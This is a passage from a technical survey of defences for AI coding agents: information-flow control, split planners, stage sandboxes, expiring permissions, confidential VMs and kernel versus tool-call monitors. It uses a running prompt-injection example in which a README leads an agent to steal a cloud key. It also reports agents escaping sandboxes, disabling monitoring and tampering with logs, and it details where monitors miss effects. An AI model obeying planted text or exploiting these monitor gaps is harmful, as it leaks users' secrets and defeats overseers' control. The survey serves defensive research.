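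The planted instruction now fails for two reasons. First, the attacker isn't among the key's permitted recipients. Second, a rule can require that only the developer's team choose where data goes, and the attacker's address came from the README, so the library's author influenced it. Kairos, the monitor that holds doubtful effects, uses the same two tests. The repaired script can still go to the git host, as long as nothing in it came from the key.

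### When the model spreads the labels

That condition is hard to meet with a language model. In an ordinary program, the system can follow each value from one variable to the next, but any word a model writes may depend on any word in its prompt. The only safe label for its output is therefore the combination of all the labels in the prompt.

In the running example, once the agent has read the README and the key, the rules would label everything it writes as text that the library's author may have influenced and that only the developer may receive. They would then refuse its push and any command that untrusted text isn't allowed to influence. These labels would spread to the files the agent edits, and then to the next agent that reads those files. After a few days, most of the project would have labels that permit almost nothing.

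Somebody can check the data and remove a label by hand, but that brings back the stream of approval requests that people stop reading. The developer can instead loosen the labelling rules, but every exception is a possible leak. This is the best argument against information-flow control for agents, and the proposals that withstand it all avoid letting a single model read everything and do everything.

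### How CaMeL keeps the plan clean

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system called CaMeL that splits the work between two models. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the outside material. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which calls the tools.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
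3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, it passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which the interpreter labels as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the arguments with the security policy.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain a planted instruction. The instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes. It can still mislead the second model into returning the wrong address for Bob, so splitting the models isn't enough. The policy in step 4 catches the wrong address because the address is labeled as coming from notes that other people could edit.

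On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The guarantee holds whatever the planted text contains, as long as the interpreter and the policy are correct, but it doesn't cover attacks that only change the content of a text, such as a false summary of an email. By contrast, the low attack rates that Progent and Kairos achieved were measured against particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do better.

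How well this would work for coding is an open question. AgentDojo's users ask for things like payments and bookings, where a model can often plan the steps from the request alone. An agent fixing a test can't know which file to open until it has read the error message. The planning model could write a loop that runs the test, passes the error to the second model and gets back the name of a file to open. The policy would have to let untrusted text choose a file in /work/app but never a network host, which seems reasonable for most projects. The second model would also have to write the fix, so the code would be labeled untrusted from the start, and running the test would execute it.

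### Stages that each lack something

CaMeL's split works only if the part that reads untrusted text can't reach the tools. Wang and Zheng note that such designs assume a lower layer enforces this separation, and Sandlock can do that with kernel rules. They start from Willison's "lethal trifecta", an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A single sandbox can't separate the three, because an ordinary agent step often needs all of them.

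Sandlock can instead run a task as a pipeline, a chain of commands in which each passes its output to the next. Each stage has its own rules for files, network and other resources. In Wang and Zheng's short demonstration, one stage reads a private file and a second converts the text to capitals. The second stage receives the text through the pipe but can't open the file's folder. In one of their checks, a stage without permission for a private folder failed to read it, while the adjacent stage succeeded.

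The original task of the running example would divide like this:

| Stage | What it can read | Network | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The list of required libraries | Package registry only | The library's files, including the README |
| Repair | Those files and /work/app | None | A patch |
| Publish | The patch | Git host only | A commit in the team's repository |

The planted instruction reaches only the repair stage, which can't access the cloud key or the network. The publish stage can connect only to a destination the developer has fixed, and it uploads the patch without running it.

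This avoids the problem of spreading labels, because nobody has to track how the model used what it read. The repair stage's output can't contain a key that the stage never had. A developer who wants one protection from this family should probably start with this one, since it needs no labels and no special language.

Each stage also needs its own conversation with the model. If all three stages share one, the README is still in the prompt when the agent reaches the publish stage. The repair stage has no network, so the harness has to send that stage's requests to the model from outside the sandbox.

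Wang and Zheng name two further limits. Sandlock restricts what a stage can do but not what it sends through the pipe, so a hijacked repair stage can still put harmful code in the patch. The author also has to find a sound way to divide the task into stages. Fixing the failing test divides easily, but the deployment task may not, because testing a deployment script can require the key, the network and the library's code at once.

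### Permissions that end with their purpose

A task that can't be split into separate processes may still be split into stages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, observes that agents often keep a permission for the whole task when they need it for only one step. His system, Portico, sits between the model and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions when the reason for them has passed. It takes its rules from a contract for the task, which lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and what it may never have.

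In his main example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file, `src/api.py`, into another, `src/serialization.py`:

| Event | Portico's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | The agent can use the first file, its test and the test command |
| The agent tries to read some packaging notes | Refuse, because the contract forbids them |
| The agent requests the second file | Issue temporary handles for reading and writing it |
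| The tests pass | Withdraw the handles |
| The agent tries an old handle again | Refuse |

A handle is a reference that the agent must present to use a file, because knowing the file's name isn't enough. Each handle covers one file, one kind of action and one time period, and Portico checks it at every use.

The model can't decide when the period ends. Portico starts the tests itself and reads the result, and it also accepts signals from the program that manages the task or from an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has finished, Portico records the claim but does not act on it. An injected agent could keep a permission longer by leaving the tests broken, but the permission still expires when the work phase ends.

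Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. The agents mostly ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder 30B. Both versions completed the same tasks. Portico blocked all ten attempts to reuse a permission after it should have ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test with leftover write permissions, forbidden writes went through in all six cases without withdrawal and in none of the six with Portico.

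These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they were almost certain to, since the second version differed only in never withdrawing permissions. They don't show how often a real attacker would benefit from a leftover permission. Another of his tests is more informative about the model's behaviour. When the agent could see every action that the contract might ever allow, under the same enforcement, the number of forbidden actions it proposed rose from 67 to 84 over four episodes. The system blocked them all, but hiding permissions that the agent doesn't need may keep it from wasting effort on forbidden actions.

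Portico's guarantees depend on a correct description of what each tool call does, which is difficult for shell commands. Portico sorts these into known types where it can, and otherwise refuses them or asks for approval. Withdrawing a permission also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If it has read the cloud key, the key stays in its prompt after the handle expires. Expiry is therefore much better at stopping later writes and commands than at protecting a secret the agent has already read.

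### Tokens for single calls

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) shortens the life of a permission even further. The agent starts with no usable permissions. For each tool call, it must obtain a signed token that names the agent, session, action and resource. In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent can get one only after obtaining a token for checking the balance. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the token before passing on the call.

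An agent can hand part of its authority to a helper agent, but the helper's token must keep the same action and resource. The token's budget can't exceed that of the calling agent's token, it can't expire later, and the number of further handovers allowed must shrink at each step. So a hijacked helper can't end up with more authority than the agent that called it.

AgentCap also addresses the problem of the tainted model. It checks where sensitive arguments came from instead of labeling everything the model writes. The policy marks which arguments are sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap allows the payment if the recipient appears in the user's request or another trusted source, and blocks it if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. An agent that has read a poisoned document can therefore keep working. But planted text may still influence which of several trusted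 values the model picks, such as which of the user's own accounts it pays from.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark with planted instructions:

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Fall in normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% and 5.09% | 3.1 percentage points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% and 0% | 7.2 points |
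| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% and 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% and 0% | 5.9 points |

The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o changed only the agent's written answer, used an argument that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. Issuing and checking a token took well under a millisecond.

Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of its normal tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. Progent's developers had reported almost no loss in task completion. Suresh and Gao attribute the difference to Progent's generated rules, which often restricted an argument to values the model had expected.

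The comparison favours AgentCap in one respect, because its policies were written by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, while Progent had to generate its rules during the run. AgentCap's policies were fixed before any attacks were run, but a developer who opens a coding session has no list of everything the agent will be asked to do. Each figure also comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

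AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused call or other anomaly. Three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, at which point AgentCap withdraws all of the agent's permissions. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so by this formula a single refusal would block payments until the agent had made about 79 normal calls. Text that provokes one refused call could therefore stop an honest agent from doing its job, though this is much less harmful than a theft.

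AgentCap can also express the rule the deployment task needed, by forbidding an agent to hold two kinds of permission in the same session. Because these exclusions are simpler than Dogwood's conditions, a program can check them before anyone uses the policy. For a customer service policy with eight permissions, the checker examined all 28 pairs and found none that combined sensitive data with outside communication. It also found a permission that no agent could ever obtain, because its prerequisite conflicted with an exclusion. A token to read the cloud key may expire after 30 seconds, but the ban on contacting outside hosts has to last as long as the key remains in the prompt.

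## The case for a separate kernel or separate hardware

AgentCap's record of what an agent has read helps only while the program that keeps it has not been compromised. On a developer's laptop, that program runs on the same kernel as the agent's commands. The Landlock rules, the seccomp filter and the container also depend on that kernel, so a flaw that gives the agent's code control of the kernel defeats all these protections at once.

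The kernel manages the memory of every process, so code that controls the kernel can switch off the file checks, read any credential the supervisor holds and rewrite the log, however good the policy is. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, therefore proposes running the supervisor where the agent can't reach it, even after the agent has taken over its own operating system.

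A kernel also gives an attacker many system calls to try. HackerNoon's *Kubernetes Security Starts With the Syscall* counts roughly 450 on an ordinary Linux PC. The ai-jail filter blocks 43, leaving about 400, and each of those runs kernel code that may contain a bug.

### Why stronger models matter here

An attacker who planted an instruction in a README used to also need a working kernel exploit, but a capable model might find a way out of the sandbox by itself. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* reports on SandboxEscapeBench, which tested nine models on 18 ways of escaping a container. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped about half the time. Where the container had a common configuration mistake, such as access to Docker's control socket, the leading models always escaped.

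Both of those models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the article takes the figures from the founder of Edera, which sells isolation based on virtual machines. Also, an agent that finds Docker's control socket doesn't need a kernel flaw to escape the container, so the result is partly an argument for configuring containers properly, which takes much less work than replacing them.

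Abdollahi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on agents that escaped several kinds of sandbox during training. They add that later audits found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Either action could hide an attack from a developer who relies on reading the log afterwards.

### What has to be free of flaws

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a protection to hold. Its size matters, and so does how much of it the agent's code can interact with directly, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that none of their requests can reach.

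| | What the agent's code can address | What must be free of flaws to protect the host | Does it protect the agent's machine from the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel, through every system call the filter allows | The host kernel and the container's settings | No |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The second kernel or, if that falls, the part of the host kernel it can still call | No |
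| MicroVM | Its own kernel, some virtual devices and the hypervisor | The hypervisor and the software behind the virtual devices | No |
| Confidential virtual machine | The same as in a microVM | The same as for a microVM | Yes, if the processor and its firmware are sound |

gVisor answers most of the agent's system calls in its own code and asks the host kernel only for a smaller set of basic operations. An attacker normally needs one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get from there into the host. The first isn't out of the question, since Abdollahi and colleagues cite research that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

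A microVM goes further by giving the agent its own complete kernel. When a test runner inside the microVM opens a file, its system call goes to that kernel, and an agent that breaks the kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the agent still has to find a flaw in a virtual device such as the disk, or in the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* recommends microVMs for coding agents for this reason, citing recent kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become administrator.

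The host kernel is still part of the trusted computing base, and on Linux it includes the usual hypervisor, KVM. A microVM shrinks the part of the kernel an agent can attack, which is a big improvement, but Abdollahi and colleagues note that agents have escaped from virtual machines too.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor hides the machine's memory and running state from the host, including the hypervisor. This protects customers who run sensitive work on somebody else's computer. By itself it does little to contain an agent, because it doesn't protect the host from the agent's machine. Putting the supervisor in the same confidential machine doesn't help either, since an agent that takes over the machine's kernel also controls the supervisor. The hardware becomes useful when the supervisor runs in its own confidential machine.

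### How OpenShell divides the work

OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA for running agents such as Claude Code, already separates the supervisor from the agent in software. Abdollahi and colleagues describe its main parts:

- The gateway is the part that users talk to. It takes their policies and credentials and starts a supervisor for each agent.
- The supervisor checks each outgoing connection against the policy. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor opens it, adds the real credential and relays the data.
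- The broker is a small program without special privileges that starts the agent as its child process. It uses seccomp to forward the agent's network calls to the supervisor, and Landlock to limit the agent's files.
- The sandbox holds the broker and the agent. An outer barrier leaves it no network path except the channel to its supervisor.

In the running example, the developer would list the package registry and the git host in the policy. When the agent installs a library, the broker passes the connection request to the supervisor, which connects because the registry is on the list. The supervisor refuses a request for the attacker's server because that server isn't listed. Even if the agent takes over the broker, it can reach the network only through the supervisor.

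A May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor running inside every sandbox. NVIDIA now stresses that OpenShell enforces policy outside the agent process, where the model's output can't influence it. OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules during a session.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having agents try to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on the agents' requests and wrongly approved one that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is a good argument for checking an AI reviewer's approvals with ordinary software,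 but NVIDIA ran only twelve sessions, on its own product, and the report doesn't mention any attempt to break the kernel.

OpenShell's ordinary setup is weak at the kernel. In the setup NVIDIA describes in its instructions, the gateway and the sandboxes run as containers on a shared kernel, so an agent that controls the kernel could reach the supervisor in another container. NVIDIA says in the same instructions that OpenShell's isolation can't eliminate all risk.

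NVIDIA offers an optional design called Sentry. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* explains that it runs on a separate data processing unit, a network device with its own processors, and watches the agent from outside the host. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details on how it does this. The article also reports that Sentry works only on NVIDIA's own servers, so it can't be used on a laptop.

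### How Airlock moves the supervisor out

Airlock, published in November 2026, splits OpenShell across two confidential virtual machines. The workload machine holds the sandbox with the broker and the agent, and the Airlock machine holds the gateway and the supervisor. The processor and its firmware keep each machine's private memory closed to the other and to the host.

The workload machine has no network card or disk of its own. It has two virtual devices, one for files and one for network connections, and the Airlock machine serves both. When the machines start, the firmware checks that their policies match, gives them an area of memory that only they share, and stops the workload machine from sharing memory with the host. Nobody can change this arrangement while the machines run.

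The running example would go like this:

1. A process opens the failing test in /work/app. The workload machine's kernel sends the request through the shared memory, and the Airlock machine checks the path against the file policy before it opens the file on its own disk.
2. The agent follows the planted instruction and looks for the cloud key. The key is in the Airlock machine, and the agent has only a placeholder.
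3. The agent tries to contact the attacker's server. The supervisor finds no rule that allows the destination and refuses.
4. The agent connects to the package registry. The Airlock machine first records the connection in an append-only ledger outside the device, then opens it and swaps in a real credential if the registry needs one.

If the agent takes over the workload machine's kernel, it can ignore Landlock and forge messages from the broker. But its requests still go to the Airlock machine, which has always treated them as untrusted and applies its file policy even to the workload machine's administrator account.

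Airlock delays a new encrypted web connection until the ledger has confirmed the record, because nobody can take back data that has left. It records file accesses in batches, every two seconds by default, without making the agent wait. An attacker who later breaks into the Airlock machine as well can't alter the records already in the ledger, though records from the last few seconds may be lost.

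### What Airlock guarantees

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent controls everything in the workload machine and that the host may be helping it. As long as the hardware, the firmware and the Airlock machine are sound, they make four guarantees:

- File and network requests remain subject to the policy.
- The agent can't directly read credentials kept in the Airlock machine.
- The host can't read or alter the traffic between the two machines.
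- The agent can't change or suppress the audit log.

Airlock's threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and hardware flaws. It also excludes misuse of services that the policy allows. An agent that is allowed to push code to the git host can therefore push the company's source code to an attacker's account there, and Airlock will record the push but not block it. An agent working with a hostile host could also leak data through the timing of its actions.

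The code that has to be correct is still large. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines, some in parts that nobody has to trust, and a careful team could review that much. But the Airlock machine also runs an ordinary Linux kernel, which is far too large for Anderson to have accepted as verifiable. The agent can't make system calls to this kernel, which removes most of the ways it could attack a shared kernel. But it can still send the kernel data, because by default the kernel processes incoming network packets for speed, and a flaw in that code could let the agent get past Airlock.

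### What Airlock costs

No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when the paper appeared. The researchers used an emulator to check that Airlock works, then measured its speed on a Radxa development board, imitating the missing features in software. They call the results a best-effort approximation and expect lower overhead on real hardware.

Socket throughput, the rate at which data moves between the agent's side and the supervisor's, was 51 to 70 percent lower than between two processes in one virtual machine. The slowest result, 4.1 gigabits a second, was still faster than the board's own network port, which handles 2.5. Very short messages travelled slightly faster than they did within one virtual machine.

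Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. The exception was a program that waits for each small write to be stored on disk before it continues. Its throughput fell by 35%, and its typical wait was two and a half times as long. Databases often write this way, so a test suite that uses one might run more slowly.

On 12 ordinary agent tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 seconds with standard OpenShell to 91.4 with Airlock and 95.0 with the ledger switched on. The increase is small because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Work on the machine itself took 33% longer, and the reported tests didn't include a large software build, where the slowdown would matter most.

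### Three products whose isolation wasn't enough

Three flaws reported in the second half of 2026 affected products that isolate agents or their code.

The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that an agent inside the Linux virtual machine of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could read and write files across the user's whole Mac. The design relied on the virtual machine's kernel to keep the agent out of a shared folder containing the entire host file system. Anthropic closed a July report of the flaw without a fix. The latest version runs in the cloud by default, but according to the article, people who run it locally are still exposed.

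In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that code in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, could get data past its network filter through an approved server. The filter's makers had assumed that approving the first destination was enough to control where the data ended up. The security company AIR, which found the flaw, says Vercel needs time to develop a patch. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

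Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps their credentials outside the VMs, in a proxy on the host. PCQuest reports that a changed third-party agent kit could still make the product disclose credentials to destinations the developer hadn't approved. Docker had assumed that an approval would remain valid after the kit changed. Version 0.55.0, released on 30 November, enforces the approved destinations.

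Only the Cowork case involved a kernel flaw, and that flaw was in the inner kernel, whose compromise a virtual machine is supposed to contain. The damage came from what the host had shared with the virtual machine. In the other two cases, the agent didn't need to break out. Isolation limits where code runs, but it doesn't by itself protect a shared folder, make a network filter accurate or control who may receive a credential. Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle* similarly warns that code in a Cloudflare microVM "can use everything you place inside it".

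Airlock would probably have prevented the Cowork problem, because it checks file requests outside the agent's machine and gives that machine only its own part of the disk. It would not reliably have stopped the other two, because it does not cover misuse of approved services and relies on its supervisor to send each credential to the right place, which Docker's proxy failed to do.

### Is a process sandbox enough for a developer?

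OpenAI gives practical reasons for confining Codex's commands on the developer's own system instead of moving them to a virtual machine. A developer's laptop is a personal environment that changes all the time, reproducing it in a container takes work, and some tasks need tools that run only on the host.

OpenAI relies on the model's training as well as the process sandbox, and doesn't claim that the sandbox is enough by itself. It gives an example of harm that is still possible: an agent alters a package in the project folder, and the developer's editor later runs that package outside the sandbox. A microVM with the same folder mounted would have the same problem.

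The case for a separate kernel is also weaker on a laptop than in a data centre. Edera's founder argues that when thousands of customers share a kernel, any of them could attack the others, but a laptop usually has one user and a few agents. Codex lets commands read the cloud key by default, so the developer should block access to that file before considering a hypervisor.

But a microVM no longer adds much overhead. Fedora Magazine's setup uses the familiar container commands and starts in hundreds of milliseconds, though the developer has to set the memory by hand because the defaults are too small. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that send every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) to a separate Linux sandbox that can access only chosen folders and hosts. Starting one takes two commands. Most of the remaining work is installing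 the project's tools a second time.

A process sandbox with the secrets blocked seems adequate for a developer who watches the agent work on a familiar project. A separate kernel is worth an afternoon of setup if the agent runs unattended for hours or builds code from strangers, and it will become more worthwhile as models get better at finding flaws. Nobody can yet buy the hardware Airlock was designed for. It would first make sense for companies that host agents for many customers, or laboratories that train models they don't yet trust.

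## Does the checkpoint see everything the agent causes?

Moving the supervisor to a separate machine makes it hard to tamper with, but it can still check only the requests that reach it. Anderson also required that every access go through the checkpoint, and the proposals differ on where that is possible. Tool-call rules can check only the request the agent declares. Kernel rules can check the effects of that request, but without information about the reason for them.

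*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what the kernel can miss. An instruction hidden in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. When an agent hands work to a helper with more permissions, the kernel handles this as ordinary communication between two processes. The paper proposes translating each tool's permissions into limits that the kernel enforces. It offers an architecture and a security analysis but no measurements.

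### One test program, three views

Suppose the agent in the running example follows the planted instruction. It writes, builds and runs a small test program. The program tests the library, but it also opens the cloud key and tries to upload it.

| Step | Tool-call hook | Kernel monitor | Network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the source code | The file's path and the new text | A write to that file | Nothing |
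| The agent builds the program | The text of the build command | The compiler, the files it reads and the program it writes | Nothing, unless the build downloads something |
| The agent runs the program | The program's name | A new process | Nothing |
| The program reads its test data | Nothing | The file it opens | Nothing |
| The program opens the cloud key | Nothing | The file it opens | Nothing |
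| The program tries to upload the key | Nothing | A connection to a numeric address | The host's name and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, the contents |

The build and run commands look the same whether the program tests the library or steals the key. The hook receives the source code when the agent writes it, but blocking the theft at that point would require determining from the text what the program will do. That is difficult even for an expert when the code is long or the attacker has disguised it.

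The kernel monitor can block the attempt to open the key, but only if somebody has already marked the key as secret or left it off the allowlist, because the monitor otherwise handles the key and the test data in the same way. The proxy can block a connection to a host that nobody approved, but it can't trace the data back to a file.

Sometimes an attack looks harmless in every monitor's records. AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, describes a hypothetical agent that a web page has misled into adding a backdoor while tidying up code. A tool monitor would record that a script ran successfully, and a system monitor would record that a shell wrote to a file.

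### Prempti checks what the agent declares

Prempti is an experimental tool that checks a coding agent's tool calls before they run. The Falco project, which makes an open-source security monitor for servers and containers, announced it in May 2026. Prempti uses the agent's hooks, which can also apply Cedar rules. It supports Claude Code, and the developers plan to add Codex.

When the agent proposes a tool call, a hook sends the details to Falco's rule engine. The engine compares the tool's name, the command text, the file path and the working folder with its rules. CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes three possible verdicts:

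- Allow, and the tool call goes ahead.
- Deny, and the agent receives the reason.
- Ask, and the user decides.

The default rules cover six areas. They prompt the user before file access outside the project folder and deny access to sensitive paths, including cloud credentials. They check for attempts to switch off the agent's own sandbox and for known threats such as destructive commands. They also cover tampering with MCP settings or the agent's stored commands, and changes that could outlast the session, such as new git hooks. A monitor mode records what the rules would have done but blocks nothing, and the developers suggest running it for a few sessions before turning on enforcement.

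In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso calls the moment when the agent decides to act the "most natural enforcement point". The practical case for this is good, because Prempti needs no administrator rights or kernel module and runs on Linux, macOS and Windows. In the running example, its rule on cloud credentials should stop the agent from opening the key with its file-reading tool.

The rule wouldn't stop the test program. Prempti's developers say that if an agent builds a malicious program and runs it, Prempti receives the build and run commands but can't observe what the program does. Grasso adds that a determined agent may find a path that the hook doesn't cover. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* says that coverage is strongest for structured tools, such as those that read and edit files, and advises users to add a sandbox and kernel monitoring.

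Shell commands are harder to judge, even when the dangerous part is in the command itself, because the same operation can be written in many ways. One sample rule looks for commands that pass text straight to a shell for execution. Grasso's version searches for three pieces of text, and the version CNCF published eight days later searches for seven, but a longer list is only a partial remedy.

### NVIDIA's case for limits in the operating system

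NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, wants the main limits in the operating system, where they would also apply to the test program. The team divides its controls into two groups:

| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Mandatory | Prevent data theft and remote control |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | Protect files that run automatically later |
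| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Protect hooks, skills and MCP settings |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Hide secrets and details of the machine |
| Sandbox the whole development environment and everything it starts | Recommended | Cover hooks and MCP startup scripts |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Contain kernel exploits |
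| Ask again for every exception to the isolation rules | Recommended | Stop one approval from covering many actions |
| Supply secrets only where a task needs them | Recommended | Keep credentials away from the agent |
| Manage how long each sandbox lasts | Recommended | Stop code and secrets from piling up |

Surprisingly, blocking reads is only a recommendation. That ranking makes sense if the network rule is tight, because a stolen key is useless to an attacker who can't receive it. But the agent in the running example needs access to the git host, and an attacker can have an account and receive the key there. A developer who keeps a cloud key on the machine should treat blocking reads as mandatory.

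NVIDIA also thinks that operating-system limits should make bans on particular commands redundant, though it would keep the bans in case the sandbox is badly configured. This is persuasive for commands that affect the local machine, but less so for MCP tools and other services, where a tool-call rule can distinguish between actions that look the same at the kernel level.

### How often tool-call checks miss the effect

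Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, tested checks at both levels on the same recorded agent runs. Their own system, also called ActPlane, enforces rules in the kernel through eBPF and tells the agent which rule it broke. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as "run tests before committing", and had an agent generate five runs per rule.

Two of the five runs obeyed the rule. In the other three, the agent broke it through a tool call, a script it had written earlier, or a supporting file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed all 190 runs under five systems and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent then resumed following the rule.

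| System | Where it checks | Violations resolved, out of 114 | Errors on obedient runs, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that reviews each call | Tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | Tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data flow between tools | Tool call | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Kernel | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane without explanations detected 75.4% of violations, compared with 77.2% for full ActPlane and between 34% and 40% for the three tool-call systems. It seems to do worst on violations because the agent usually didn't change course after an unexplained refusal, so those cases didn't count as resolved. That matters for an honest agent that needs to finish its work, but detection matters more with a hijacked agent, because the developer wants to stop the harm.

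All five systems did about equally well when the agent broke the rule directly, but the three tool-call systems caught almost no violations hidden behind a harmless-looking file. This is the best available evidence that the blind spot in the first table matters in practice. But ActPlane's own developers ran the test, and the violations weren't responses to planted instructions. They also didn't test any system that combined checks on tool calls with checks in the kernel.

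### What the kernel's view leaves out

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) argues for judging commands by their effects, using an example in which an agent runs the same upload command twice. The first upload sends a harmless status report. Before the second, the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report. A rule that looks only at the command's text must treat both uploads alike.

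Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the files, records the system calls and holds outgoing requests at a proxy. It uses these records to infer simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and tracks which files now contain confidential data. If the policy allows all the actions, Tether saves the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

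The researchers replayed recorded runs from two sets of software tasks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands before they run, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy, Auto Mode wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, but it caught 89.2% of the attacks. With or without the policy, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

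Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and Tether could interpret it. The main results leave out runs that used background processes or databases, although a stricter policy could block many of those without interpreting them. The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it might do worse on new tasks.

Some of the false alarms occur because the kernel has little information about an agent's purpose. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file it can, including secret ones. Tether must then treat the agent as having read the secrets, so it blocks later actions. This caused 17 of the 74 false alarms, and Sistla and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls.

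A kernel monitor can also miss effects on the local machine. In a test of an early version of Tether, 40% of another AI agent's attacks succeeded because Tether did not track some ways of reaching a file, such as hard links, which give the same file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, no attacks succeeded. Some kernel features, including io_uring and shared memory, move data without the usual read and write calls, so Tether blocks them. Although the kernel has access to everything, the developers of each monitor still have to show that it records every way of reaching or moving data.

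The monitor can also miss changes made inside separate services. In a test of ActPlane on 361 office and administration tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 when it ran without restraints. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those. In some of the other 28, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database, that ActPlane's hooks didn't cover. In others, the harm was only in the content of messages or files, which ActPlane doesn't try to judge.

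### Files that take effect later

All these monitors check an action when it happens, but a file the agent writes can cause harm days later. In the running example, the agent may write anywhere in /work/app. Suppose it changes a settings file there that tells the developer's editor which program to start when the project opens. The write breaks no rule, and the program doesn't run during the session. When the developer opens the project the next morning, the editor starts the program with the developer's full permissions.

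The sandbox worked correctly throughout, but it didn't cover the editor because the agent hadn't started the editor. Build tools and git hooks create the same problem.

According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the security company Pillar reported in July 2026 that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could escape their sandboxes because trusted programs outside the sandboxes relied on things the agents could write or reach. Cursor and OpenAI released fixes. Google considered the two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and left them unpatched, although exploiting them requires only that a developer trust a poisoned repository.

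The first defence is to protect configuration files from the agent, including those inside the project folder. NVIDIA would not let the developer approve such a change through the development environment, only make it by hand. This removes the risk that a tired developer clicks "yes", but somebody has to list the files, and a new editor extension may add another. The list also can't include every file that other programs execute. For example, an agent that fixes tests has to edit test files, which the developer will eventually run.

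The stronger defence is therefore to put the whole development environment in the sandbox, including the editor, its extensions, the hooks and the MCP startup scripts. If the editor then starts a planted program, that program runs under the same limits as the agent and can't open the cloud key. This is less convenient, because the editor also loses access to the developer's other files.

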